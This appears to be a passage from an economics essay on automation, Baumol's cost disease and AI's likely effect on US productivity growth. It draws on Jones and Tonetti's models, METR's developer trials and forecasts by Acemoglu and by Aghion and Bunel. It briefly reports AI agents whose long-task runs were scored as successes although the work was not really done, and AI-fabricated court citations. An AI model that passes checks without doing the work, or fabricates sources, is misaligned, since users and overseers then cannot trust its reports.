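The pattern across industries fits one-time gains much better. *What Explains the Post-2004 U.S. Productivity Slowdown?* (2017) finds that manufacturing, wholesale trade and retail trade accounted for over 80% of the decline in productivity growth, but only 28% of hours worked in the business sector. These include the industries that had reorganised most around computers. The economist John Fernald, quoted in Equitable Growth's *I Draw a Different Message from John Fernald's Calculations than He Does* (2014), likewise places the slowdown in industries that make IT or use it heavily, and calls it a return to normal after an exceptional decade.

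A retailer that cuts its stock from eight weeks of sales to four keeps the gain, but it cannot repeat the cut every few years because its shelves would eventually be empty. Byrne and colleagues think that by the mid-2000s companies had made the easiest improvements to supply chains, middle management and administration. They also say that newer uses of IT in health care and education may take longer to raise productivity, so the return to normal productivity growth might not be permanent.

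This explanation has the best support of the four, but it is also the least specific. It doesn't explain why the easy gains ran out around 2004 rather than in 1999 or 2010, and it would have been hard to use for prediction.

*Must-read*, a post on the same Equitable Growth site, argues that strong demand probably caused a large part of the surge, perhaps 30 to 50%, because companies improve faster when they are busy. That could be true of the late 1990s, but productivity grew fastest in 2002, at 4.3%, just after a recession, which fits the evidence of cost-cutting better.

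Weak links may also partly explain why the surge ended. Computers' share of business income fell from 4.3% to 3.0%, so the same yearly increase in computing adds 30% less to output. A 30% cut to the 1.09 points that using IT contributed in the late 1990s is a loss of about 0.3 points a year, less than a fifth of the 1.8-point slowdown after 2004.

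## Seventy years of automation in American industry

Information technology sped up American growth for nine years, but even in the slower decades before and after, growth stayed far above what Baumol's strict formula predicts. Baumol assumed that activities that improve slowly would continue to do so, but machines have kept taking over such activities from people, and an activity tends to improve faster once a machine does it.

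### Two opposite pulls on the capital share

*A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change* (2024), by Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu, builds this observation into a theory of steady growth. Benjamin Jones had earlier worked on the weak-link model with Aghion and Charles Jones. In the new model, production needs many complementary tasks, each done by either people or machines.

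Advances in automation have two opposing effects on the capital share, the fraction of income that goes to the owners of machines, software and buildings. When machines improve at the tasks they already do, Baumol's effect shrinks those tasks' share of spending, which lowers the capital share. Automating another task raises the capital share, because money that used to pay wages now pays for the machine. If the two effects balance, the capital share stays constant and the economy can grow at a steady rate, even while people still do much of the work.

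Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) note in *Data-Driven Automation* that the balance requires tasks to be complements. If tasks were good substitutes, better machines would also raise the capital share, and nothing would lower it again.

Growth stays steady in this model because workers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. Suppose an economy needs 100 tasks in fixed proportions and has 100 workers doing one each. Machines take over two of the tasks, and the two displaced workers help with the other 98, so each of those gets about 2% more labour. The human tasks are the bottleneck, so total output rises by about 2%, provided the machines' output rises as much. The next year, machines take over 2% of the remaining 98 tasks, and output rises by about 2% again.

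If σ is above zero, people can partly make up for scarce tasks with plentiful ones and the gain is larger. When the capital share is constant and people get no better at their own tasks, output per person grows at

growth = x / (1 − σ)

where x is the automation rate, the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. With σ at 0.3, an automation rate of 1.4% is enough for growth of 2%.

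In Baumol's model, workers also move from the fast tasks to the slow ones, but the set of slow tasks never shrinks. Here it shrinks by the same percentage every year, so steady growth requires automating fewer and fewer tasks a year. If people do two-thirds of all tasks, an automation rate of 1.4% means machines take over almost 1% of all tasks in a year. Once people do only a fifth, the same growth requires automating less than 0.3% of all tasks a year.

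### A switch that saves nothing at first

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how much of actual American growth came about this way. In their model, a machine can fully replace a person within a task, but one task cannot easily make up for another. For example, a copying machine can replace a copying clerk, but extra copies don't make up for unchecked certificates. Firms assign each task to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper.

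Automating a task saves money only after the switch, as the machine keeps improving. Suppose a weld costs $10 by hand and $12 by robot, and the robot's cost falls by 5% a year. The factory switches when the robot's cost reaches $10, so it saves nothing that day. Ten years later the robot does the weld for about $6, and a human welder would still cost $10 or more.

Arithmetic is the extreme case. According to AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*, a person takes about a minute to multiply two four-digit numbers. A smartphone does about 500 billion of these calculations in the same time and costs about 5,000 times less to run than the person costs to employ, so each multiplication is around 2.5 quadrillion times cheaper by phone. The first offices to replace their human calculators with machines got almost none of this cost reduction, because the early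 machines were expensive and not much faster than people.

In the model, productivity can grow because machines improve at their tasks (at a yearly rate m), because people improve at theirs (p), or for other reasons that affect all tasks equally (z), such as better products. With s for the capital share,

TFP growth = z + p + s × (m − p)

Every task gets growth of at least z + p. Tasks done by machines add an extra m − p, weighted by those tasks' share of costs. There is no separate term for the act of automating, so one of the paper's answers is that automation caused none of the growth.

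That answer is correct, but it depends on what counts as automation. Jones and Tonetti compare the problem to measuring how much growth comes from new companies. New companies contribute very little if Apple and Google count as new only in their first year, but almost everything if every company founded since 1900 counts as new. Similarly, economists can credit automation with only the gain at the moment a machine replaces a person, or also with everything the machine later does better than a person would have.

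### Private business, 1950 to 2023

The calculation for the American private business sector starts from official statistics, in which TFP grew by 1.2% a year and capital received 35% of income on average.

Jones and Tonetti first calculate how fast each hour of labour and each unit of capital became more effective in producing total output. Labour's effectiveness grew by 2.3% a year, while capital's fell by 1.0% a year. Capital became less effective in the age of the computer because machines took on more tasks, not because they got worse. If a firm uses ten machines for five tasks and later for ten, each task has half as many machines. The two growth rates suggest that automation spread capital across more tasks in this way and concentrated labour on fewer.

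Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. With σ at 0.3, the formula x / (1 − σ) puts automation's contribution at 2.4% a year. Subtracting this from the 2.3% leaves essentially zero (−0.1%) for z + p, the progress of people at their own tasks together with all other sources.

If z + p is −0.1%, the machines' extra improvement must account for slightly more than all of TFP growth. Dividing about 1.3 points by a capital share of 0.35 gives the gap between m and p. The unrounded figures imply that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs.

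The small improvement in people does not include gains from better education, because the official figures already count those as additional labour rather than as part of p. Jones and Tonetti think that today's college graduate, without a computer, would probably not be much better than a graduate of 1950 at inverting a matrix or writing an essay.

The 3.6 points is a minimum because Jones and Tonetti assume that the tasks machines take over first use at least as much labour as the average human task. They justify this with Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and the reverse. People are slow at long calculations, so calculation used a lot of labour, and machines took it over early. Walking across a cluttered room is easy for people but was long difficult for robots. The assumption is reasonable on average,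 but nobody has tested it on data. If machines had mostly taken over tasks that used little labour, the true gap could be below 3.6 points.

### Freezing automation in 1950

To estimate automation's contribution, Jones and Tonetti imagine that no tasks shifted from people to machines after 1950. Tractors, looms and calculating machines still improve as fast as they actually did, but only at the tasks machines already performed in 1950, and people keep doing the rest.

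In this frozen economy, nothing offsets Baumol's effect. The tasks done by machines become very cheap, and the capital share falls from about a third to practically zero by 2023, compared with an actual share of 42% that year. As the share falls, further improvements in machines add less and less to output. The economy loses 1.0 of its 1.2 percentage points of yearly TFP growth, or 87% using unrounded figures. Over the 73 years, TFP would have grown by little more than a tenth instead of about 2.4-fold.

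The experiment is an accounting exercise and cannot show what would really have happened. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that engineers who could not automate a new task would have put more effort into improving people's tools or the old machines. Still, the result fits the history of computers well. Making a machine better at a fixed set of tasks soon adds little to growth, however fast the machine improves, so growth depends on automating new tasks.

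The same calculation for individual industries gives quite different results. The freeze starts in 1950 for private business and farming and in 1987 for the others:

| | TFP growth, % a year | Human tasks automated, % a year | Machines' lead over people, points a year | Growth lost if automation had frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 87% |
| Farming | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 28% |
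| Computers and electronics | 12.8 | 4.2 | 9.5 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.7 | 2.4 | 5.5 | 57% |
| Retailing | 1.7 | 1.6 | 8.5 | 50% |
| Software and publishing | 1.8 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 50% |

The figures in the last two columns are minimums. The whole economy loses more than the industries mainly because its freeze starts 37 years earlier, so the losses have longer to build up.

Computer makers automated their own work fastest but owed the smallest share of their growth to it. Up to 9.0 of their 12.8 points of growth come from z + p, which in this industry probably means better products. Statisticians count a factory that puts twice as many transistors on a chip as having doubled its output, even if no machine took over a worker's task. The industry contributed to automation mainly through the computers that other businesses used in their offices and shops.

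Retailing looks like the opposite case. Its products hardly changed, and half or more of its growth came from automating tasks. Machines still do only about half of its tasks, compared with over 85% in computer manufacturing. The 8.5-point lead is less reliable than it looks, because the calculation divides by capital's share of retailing's income. That share is only a fifth, which magnifies small errors in the other figures.

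The software industry automated its tasks twice as fast as retailing did, yet its TFP grew at almost the same rate. The official software category also includes newspapers, books and other publishing, so it is a poor guide to programming.

### Asking ChatGPT about 1957

Everything in the calculation comes from official statistics or standard estimates except the automation rate, for which no statistics exist. Jones and Tonetti call the step of estimating it "heroic measurement". They considered hiring research assistants to read up on each industry, but used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead, which searches for sources and writes reports.

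The tool first listed 100 to 150 tasks for each industry. Each task had to be essential, possible for people to do, and present both in 1950 and today. The tool then estimated, at intervals of about a decade, how far machines had taken over each task. The share of automated tasks is a simple average of these estimates. For private business, this share rises from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023.

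Jones and Tonetti repeated their calculation with half the automation rate. The machines' lead in private business fell from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and z + p rose from −0.1% to 1.1%, nearly all of TFP growth. With that smaller lead, the minimum loss from freezing automation would be only about 3% of growth. In the software industry, the minimum lead turned negative, so the method no longer shows that machines improved faster than people.

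A mistake of this size would be easy to make. The automation rate since 1950 would be half as high if machines did 64% of tasks in 2023 instead of 81%, or if they already did 64% in 1950. It is hard to be confident of the difference when so many tasks are partly automated. When a farmer drives a tractor that pulls a plough, for example, reasonable people could call ploughing 50% or 90% automated.

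Jones and Tonetti's choice of tasks probably makes their estimated rate of automation too high. Their list includes only work that existed in 1950, so it leaves out newer human work, such as repairing computers. They treat such work as a new way of doing an old task, which keeps the model simple. But if people acquired many new tasks while machines took over old ones, the share of work left to people fell by less than the list implies. The prompt for the car industry also mistakenly tells the tool to consider what fraction of farms had automated each task.

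The accounts provide a rough check on ChatGPT's estimated automation rate of 1.7%. People presumably did not get worse at their own tasks, so z + p should be at least zero if z is not negative either. That requires an automation rate of at most about 1.6% if σ is 0.3, or 1.2% if σ is 0.5. ChatGPT's estimate is therefore near the top of the believable range, or above it, unless something else was lowering productivity.

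The choice of σ matters less than the automation rate but still matters a good deal:

| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, automation rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead, points a year | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| z + p, % a year | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.9 | 1.1 |
| Growth lost if automation had frozen in 1950 | 57% | 87% | 134% | about 3% |

The last figure in the bottom row is calculated from the lead and the capital share. A loss of 134% means TFP would have fallen since 1950.

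Jones and Tonetti started with the higher value. Their slides of 9 January 2026, *Past Automation and Future AI*, use a σ of 0.5 and give the lead as 6.2 points and the loss as 134%. In their draft of 15 January, they described the loss as "essentially all" of TFP growth and warned that the ChatGPT estimate was the main weakness in their results. Balsinde (2026), summarizing their February seminar in *Past Automation and Future AI*, puts automation's contribution to past growth at around half. The figures of 3.6 points and 87% come from the draft of 29 March, which is also marked preliminary.

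Lowering σ to 0.3 accounts for the whole revision between January and March. The underlying data hardly changed, since the March draft still gives 6.2 points and 134% when σ is 0.5. The numbers have probably changed again, because Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post from July, cites a σ of 0.2. That would put the machines' lead at roughly 3 points.

Benjamin Jones and Liu's own estimates for manufacturing do not obviously agree with these. They found that the average productivity of machines at their tasks has grown little since 1960. This may be partly because the average covers a growing set of tasks. If machines do the newest tasks least well, those tasks pull the average down even while machines improve at each older task. Benjamin Jones and Liu also assumed that productivity grows only through better machines and more automation, an assumption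 Jones and Tonetti do not make.

The direction of the result is more secure than the 87% figure. In any model where σ is below 1 and machines improve faster than people, the capital share would have fallen a long way without new automation. The actual share was 35% in 1950, 33% in both 1975 and 2000, and 42% in 2023. The spread of machines to new tasks is the obvious candidate for what kept it up. The rise after 2000 is harder to interpret. It could mean that machines were improving more slowly at their existing tasks, which would fit the productivity slowdown. But the calculation assumes perfect competition and counts all income that does not go to workers as capital income, so higher profits would also raise the measured capital share.

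### What the shift to services cost

Automation may have offset Baumol's effect, but did not eliminate it. In *Baumol's Diseases* (2008), William Nordhaus studied American industry data for 1948–2001 and found that industries with slow productivity growth raised their relative prices by nearly as much as their productivity fell behind. Their share of total spending also tended to rise.

Nordhaus measured the effect on overall growth by comparing productivity growth under the industries' actual, changing shares with what it would have been if those shares had stayed fixed. The shift towards industries with slow productivity growth lowered annual productivity growth overall by a little over half a percentage point across the half-century.

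Losing half a percentage point of annual growth, when growth is about 2%, leaves people more than a fifth poorer after 50 years than they would otherwise have been. Baumol's strict formula implies a loss about three times as large by 2001 for an economy that began in 1948 with 2% growth and a workforce split evenly between the stagnant and progressive sectors.

Other estimates of the drag are smaller. Nordhaus's later study of consumer spending since 1929 puts it at about 0.1 points, and Byrne and colleagues' figures for 1987–2013 imply about 0.2 points by the end of that period. The range of 0.1 to 0.5 points partly reflects differences in the years and kinds of output studied. Nordhaus's earlier period includes the large, one-time movement of workers out of farming and manufacturing.

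The drag may also weaken in future. In *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease*, Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi (2024) divided services into fast-improving and slow-improving ones and found that the two are substitutes, even though services as a whole are complements to goods. People who find a slow-improving service too expensive can therefore switch to a fast-improving one, which keeps the slow-improving services from absorbing the whole economy.

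All these studies measure movement between industries, while most of the automation in Jones and Tonetti's account took place within industries. The studies and the account can both be right, because spending shifted towards retailing, offices and hospitals, which looked stagnant in the 1960s, and machines later took over some of the work there.

The drag from the shift towards industries with slow productivity growth might also help explain why z is negative. When Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve at their tasks by 0.5% a year, they get a z of −0.6%. They suggest that resources may have become less well allocated over time. The drag is about the right size to be another cause, on Nordhaus's 2008 estimate, but nobody has shown that the two are connected.

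### Running to stand still

Growth should also have slowed for reasons other than Baumol's effect. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared the growth that research produces with the effort that goes into it. They measured effort as the effective number of researchers, which is research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers.

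Bloom and colleagues' clearest case is computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, a pattern known as Moore's law. But by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Across the whole American economy, research effort has grown more than twentyfold since the 1930s, but productivity growth has not risen. Bloom and colleagues calculate that the country has to double its research effort every 13 years just to keep income per person growing at the same rate.

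Jones and Tonetti build a version of this into their model. Each time the stock of ideas doubles, it takes eight times as much research to keep the stock growing at the same percentage rate. For the stock to grow by 1% a year, research has to grow by 3% a year. Research can grow that fast in the model because it uses a constant share of the economy's total output, which grows by about 3% a year.

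If growth faces both of these headwinds, a constant 2% is an achievement, and growth might have fallen without computers. Jones suggests the same of the great inventions in general, and growth accounting gives some support to this for computers. Output per hour grew by a disappointing 1.47% a year in 1973–95, the years when Solow could not find computers in the productivity statistics. Oliner and colleagues attribute 0.74 percentage points of that growth, about half, to making and using information technology.

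Removing those 0.74 points would exaggerate what computing contributed. Without the microchip, firms would have spent the same money on other equipment, and engineers would have worked on something else. Some of that investment and work would also have contributed to growth.

The automation estimates are also consistent with the view that computing sustained growth. The shares of automated tasks imply that machines took over about 1.6% of the remaining human tasks each year in 1950–75, 1.9% in 1975–2000 and 1.7% since then. The rate barely changed as computers replaced tractors and assembly lines as the main means of automation. However, these are again ChatGPT's estimates, and we can't tell from a steady rate what would have taken the computer's place if nobody had invented it.

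Automation regulates itself to some extent, which partly explains how new technologies could have cancelled two separate drags so exactly for 150 years without remarkable luck. Firms switch a task to machines when labour becomes too expensive relative to capital. Growth raises wages, so each decade of growth makes machines worth buying for more tasks. If automation moves too fast and wages stagnate, firms have less incentive to automate further.

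This mechanism makes steady growth less surprising but does not guarantee it. In Farboodi and colleagues' model, machines learn each task from data that the economy generates. If the stock of capital is fixed, the share of tasks left to people follows a power law, falling quickly at first and then ever more slowly. Halving the share might take ten years, the next halving twenty, and the one after that forty. The automation rate then declines, and so does the growth that comes from it.

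Syverson (2026) describes the past more optimistically. Technologies with many uses, such as electricity, the internal combustion engine and the computer, each made productivity grow faster. This is compatible with the idea that they sustained long-run growth. A technology that raises growth from 1.5% to 3% for nine years has produced a real acceleration, and may also have kept average growth over several decades from falling below 2%.

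The two readings predict different growth rates for the years between technologies. If inventions add to a growth rate that would be about 2% anyway, growth should return to 2% once an invention's effects fade. If growth of 2% depends on inventions, it should fall further. American output per hour grew by 1.1% a year in 1973–81 and 1.4% in 2005–18, while TFP grew by 0.0% and 0.4% respectively. Growth was well below 2% in both periods, though neither is a clean test, because oil shocks hit the first and a financial crisis hit the second.

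## AI that writes software

Programming is the first large body of work that AI is taking over. Jones and Tonetti have calculated what the American economy would gain if machines supplied infinite software. Software accounts for about 2% of GDP, so by the weak-link formula, infinite software would raise GDP once, by about 2% if σ is 0.5 and by about 0.9% if σ is 0.3.

In a talk at Stanford in May 2026, Jones said the answer was "just 2% richer" and explained that an infinite amount of any task raises GDP by that task's share. That rule holds only when σ is 0.5. At 0.3, the value in the March draft of the paper, the gain is less than half as large.

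These figures assume that the freed programmers and their computers stay idle. The table adds the gain if they move to other work:

| σ | GDP gain, inputs idle | GDP gain, inputs move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 2.9% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 4.1% |
| 0.75 | 6.2% | 8.4% |

Moving them adds about 2 percentage points in every row, because they make up 2% of the economy's inputs and now produce something else. With σ at 0.3, the total gain is 2.9%, which is only about a year and a half of ordinary growth.

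The 2% share may be too low, because Jones and Tonetti support it with the official category for software and other publishing, which leaves out programmers who work for banks, retailers and consulting firms. Doubling the share to 4%, again with σ at 0.3, gives a gain of 1.8% if the inputs stay idle and 6.0% if they move. A better count of programmers would therefore not change the result much.

### Work outside the software industry

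Software's 2% share leaves out programs that nobody has written because they would cost too much. Suppose a custom program to handle a clinic's bookings and insurance forms would cost $200,000, so the clinic keeps its receptionists instead. If the price falls to $2,000, the clinic buys the program, which takes over much of the receptionists' work. Statisticians count that work as health care, so it is not part of the 2%.

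This omission could easily matter more than the choice of σ. Suppose cheap software let firms perfectly automate tasks that take up another 8% of spending, bringing the total to 10%. With σ at 0.3 and inputs free to move, the gain would rise from 2.9% to 16%. Jones and Tonetti's experiment of freezing automation in 1950 also suggests that the omission matters. They present the software calculation as a warm-up for a fuller model in which automation spreads.

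Software also helps improve AI itself. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates that the AI company Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, largely because of AI's help (reported in Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

The fuller model has gaps too. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) points out that a single stock of ideas raises productivity in every task in the model, although firms have good reason to aim their research at the tasks that hold them back. The essay also suggests treating AI as a digital workforce that grows as fast as companies invest in it. In addition, Jones and Tonetti assume that either a person or a machine does each task, but a programmer and an AI model often do one together. When they do, better AI models also make people faster at the slow tasks.

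Jones replies, in effect, that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. A computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still decides which matrix to invert. If tasks are needed in fixed proportions, perfectly automating the first 10% of them raises output by 11%, while going from 80% to 90% doubles it. Jones's example of how long this can take is the self-driving car, which is still spreading more than 20 years after driverless cars raced across a desert in 2005.

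This reply is about when the gains arrive and is not an argument that they will eventually be 2%. Besides software, a driverless car needs sensors, permits and a good record on real roads, while a booking program needs much less. How fast cheap software spreads to other work is therefore an empirical question, and the earliest evidence comes from programming itself.

### How long a task an agent can finish

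METR times people on many tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI agents, which are models that can work through many steps on their own. A model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, and says the horizon has recently doubled about every 129 days. If that pace continued from March 2026, the best models in December would have a horizon of around 50 hours, more than a working week.

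That is an extrapolation, and the measurement is least reliable for long tasks. On tasks of more than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had scored as successes, because the model had not really done the work. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that the capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

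Work inside companies is messier than a test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own work. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. At the OpenAI ratio, a model with an extrapolated horizon of 33 hours could be trusted with tasks of about one hour at OpenAI. Some of the gap may come from the extrapolation and some from differences in how each company defines a task, but these probably don't explain all of it.

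AI models fall similarly short on other office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### How much faster programmers have become

An agent that can finish a long task may not save its user much time, because somebody still has to describe the task and check the result. In the best-known trial, run between February and June 2025, METR asked experienced developers to list tasks from their own open-source projects, then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster (Dubach 2026).

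This result is now out of date. METR (2026) ran a second trial, starting in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time per task by 18% for the ten developers returning from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, which METR attributes partly to lower pay, and 30 to 50% of developers held back some of their tasks. One admitted avoiding issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

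Leaving even one task out of a trial can badly distort its estimate of how much time AI saves. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take 2 hours each by hand and one that takes 20. AI saves 5% of the time on each small task and 90% on the large one. Across all ten tasks it saves about half the developer's time, but if the developer leaves out the large one, the trial measures a saving of 5%.

Surveys avoid this problem but have a worse one, because they rely on people to judge their own speed, which the 2025 trial showed they do badly. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the typical respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI tools but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. The difference is plausible because people also use AI for jobs that were not worth doing by hand. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about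 the earlier trial.

METR's newest design compares one AI model with another. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI models, and randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a small pilot on a task where success is easy to measure, and it does not show how much either model helps compared with working without AI. But it suggests that the results from 2025 are a poor guide to the tools of late 2026.

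### The queue for code review

The most useful evidence for the bottleneck argument comes from whole firms. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 300 million records of software work at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. It compared firms that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all, assuming that all of them would otherwise have followed similar paths.

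Early AI assistants, which mainly suggest code as the programmer types, had small effects. Agents had much larger ones, with programmers writing 30% more lines of code and submitting 23% more packages of changes for review. But the number of finished jobs did not rise significantly, and Chen and Stratton can rule out an increase of more than 12%. The jobs also do not seem to have become bigger.

The delay occurred in code review, where a colleague reads new code before it goes into use. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and more of the code needed revision. This is similar to the pile of unchecked certificates in the two-task office, except that the faster copying machine would also make more mistakes.

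Even without slower reviews, finished output should have risen much less than the quantity of code. Dubach puts writing code at 25 to 35% of the work of producing software. If that part becomes 30% faster and the rest stays the same, Amdahl's law gives a 6 to 9% gain in output. Chen and Stratton's data could not reliably distinguish a gain of that size from no gain. Their measurements of reviews are therefore stronger evidence of a bottleneck than the flat output is. On Dubach's figures, infinitely fast coding would raise output by a third to a half if the other steps did not speed up.

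Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, expects the need for checking to limit AI's productivity gains in most skilled work. Unlike a spreadsheet's arithmetic, he argues, AI's output can be wrong but look convincing, so anyone accountable for the result has to check it. He calls the time this takes a verification tax. In one of his examples, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed a court motion containing citations that AI had made up, and the opposing lawyers noticed. In a large study of customer support, AI raised productivity by about 14%, which Frey attributes partly to the tasks being standard and their results easy to judge.

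Frey's argument is right about many firms today but may not hold for long. He relies on the 19% slowdown, which METR had already described as out of date two months earlier. He also treats checking as work for people, but machines have long run automatic tests, and AI agents can write more of them and review each other's code. If agents become reliable enough for firms to trust these checks, the review queue will shrink. It probably won't shrink where only an expert can recognise a mistake or where the law requires a person to take responsibility.

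There is less evidence about steps other than review. Chen and Stratton count a job as finished only once the code is in use, so slow testing or deployment would also lower their measure of output, but they attribute the delay to review. Deciding what to build may be harder to automate than testing or deployment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Companies train models largely on problems that a computer can mark, and nobody has an automatic way to mark a choice of what to build.

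### Productivity in 2026

Output per hour in US nonfarm businesses grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, but only 0.3% in manufacturing, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Over the year to that quarter, it grew 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The third quarter therefore accounted for more than two-fifths of the year's growth, and the previous three quarters averaged an annual rate of about 1.6%.

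Growth of 2.1% is above the 1.4% of 2005–18 but well below the 2.9% of 1995–2004. One good year does not establish a new trend, since growth changed by far more than this between 2004 and 2006.

Analysts have so far credited AI with little of this. The Federal Reserve economists who studied the data-centre boom saw no large effect on the whole economy. In April, Frey cited a San Francisco Fed measure that removes the effect of running people and machines harder. It showed growth of only 0.2% over the previous year, while the headline figure for the last quarter of 2025 was an annual rate of 1.8%. Comparing a year with a quarter exaggerates the difference, and both figures predate the recent acceleration.

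The evidence from software firms also suggests that AI coding has contributed little directly to growth. Chen and Stratton's estimates allow for agents having raised software output by at most 12%. If that had happened at every American firm, GDP would be about 0.24% higher, since software makes up 2% of it. Spread over two years, that would add 0.12 percentage points to annual growth, which is too little to detect in quarterly figures that swing by whole points. This calculation excludes AI's effect on other kinds of work. It also excludes data centres, which raise output per hour by giving the economy more equipment.

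### Two forecasts that differ tenfold

Jones and Tonetti cite two forecasts of how much AI will add to annual TFP growth over the ten years from 2024. Daron Acemoglu expects less than 0.1 percentage points. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who question some of his empirical choices, estimate 0.7 points.

Both forecasts multiply the share of the economy's work that AI takes on by the average saving on that work, as in Hulten's theorem. Acemoglu assumes that AI could affect roughly 20% of work and that firms will find it profitable to use AI on 23% of that within ten years, or 4.6% of all work. AI saves about 27% of the labour on this work, or about 14% of its total cost, since labour is only part of the cost. The product is a gain of about 0.7% over the decade.

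Aghion and Bunel use the same formula with other published values for its inputs. Their estimates range from about 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, and 0.7 is the median. No single input has to be wildly different to produce a tenfold gap, because the formula multiplies them. The right-hand column below is an illustration and does not show their own inputs:

| | Acemoglu | Inputs that would give 0.7 points |
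|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI could affect | 20% | 40% |
| Part of it where firms use AI within ten years | 23% | 60% |
| Saving in total cost on that work | 14.4% | 29% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 7% |
| TFP gain per year, percentage points | 0.07 | 0.7 |

The 23% figure now looks the most out of date. It comes from a study of computer vision, where a firm often had to pay for a custom system to recognise its own products or parts. Firms can now subscribe to a general-purpose AI model and use it for many kinds of work the same day. METR reported in February 2026 that Claude Code, an agent Anthropic had launched a year earlier, already wrote about 4% of the code changes on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code. Software may be an unusually easy case, but there seems little reason to expect adoption elsewhere to follow the costs of computer vision.

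The 20% is probably too low as well. It is based on researchers' 2023 judgments about which tasks a language model could speed up. At that time, no model could work on its own for several hours. Models can now do so in software, but their weaker results on judgment and on Epoch's office work suggest that the share has risen less elsewhere.

Evidence from 2026 does not clearly show a labour saving larger than 27%. If workers produce 1.4 to 2 times as much value, as METR's respondents reported, the same work takes 29 to 50% less labour. But Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment at firms that adopted agents. With the same staff, a rise in output of at most 12% means a labour saving of at most 11%. Their data end in March 2026 and include programmers who hardly used the agents, so the saving for regular users is probably higher.

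With only the first two inputs raised to the values in the right-hand column, Acemoglu's formula gives about 0.35 points a year, half of Aghion and Bunel's 0.7. To reach 0.7, firms would also have to save about twice as much on each task, which code review has so far prevented. The formula counts only savings on existing work, so neither forecast includes new products or faster research.

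## AI that does research

Faster research is the most plausible way for AI to raise the growth rate and not only the level of output. Any number of firms can use the same idea at once, so if AI helps somebody invent a better battery, every firm that uses batteries can gain, whereas cutting a clinic's paperwork saves money for that clinic. Some ideas also speed up research itself, which then produces more ideas.

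A single jump in the speed of research would not raise growth permanently. In the standard model, leaving out constants,

growth of ideas = R / A^(1−φ)

where A is the stock of ideas, R is research effort, and φ describes how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. If φ is below 1, the same effort produces slower growth as ideas accumulate. Jones and Tonetti set 1 − φ at 3, which is why each doubling of ideas calls for eight times as much research in their model.

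If AI doubled research effort overnight and then gave no further help, the stock of ideas would grow twice as fast at first, but its growth would fall back to the old rate as ideas accumulated. The stock would end up 26% larger than it would have been otherwise (the cube root of 2 is about 1.26). To keep growth higher, AI has to make research effort grow faster year after year.

### Handing over the search for ideas

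Aghion and colleagues apply the weak-link model to research. Machines already do some of the tasks, such as sequencing genomes, and people do the rest. If AI takes over one batch of tasks and then stops, the remaining human tasks limit the pace, and as long as φ is below 1 the result is a level effect. If AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, and ideas grow permanently faster:

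growth of ideas = (n + x / (1 − σ)) / (1 − φ)

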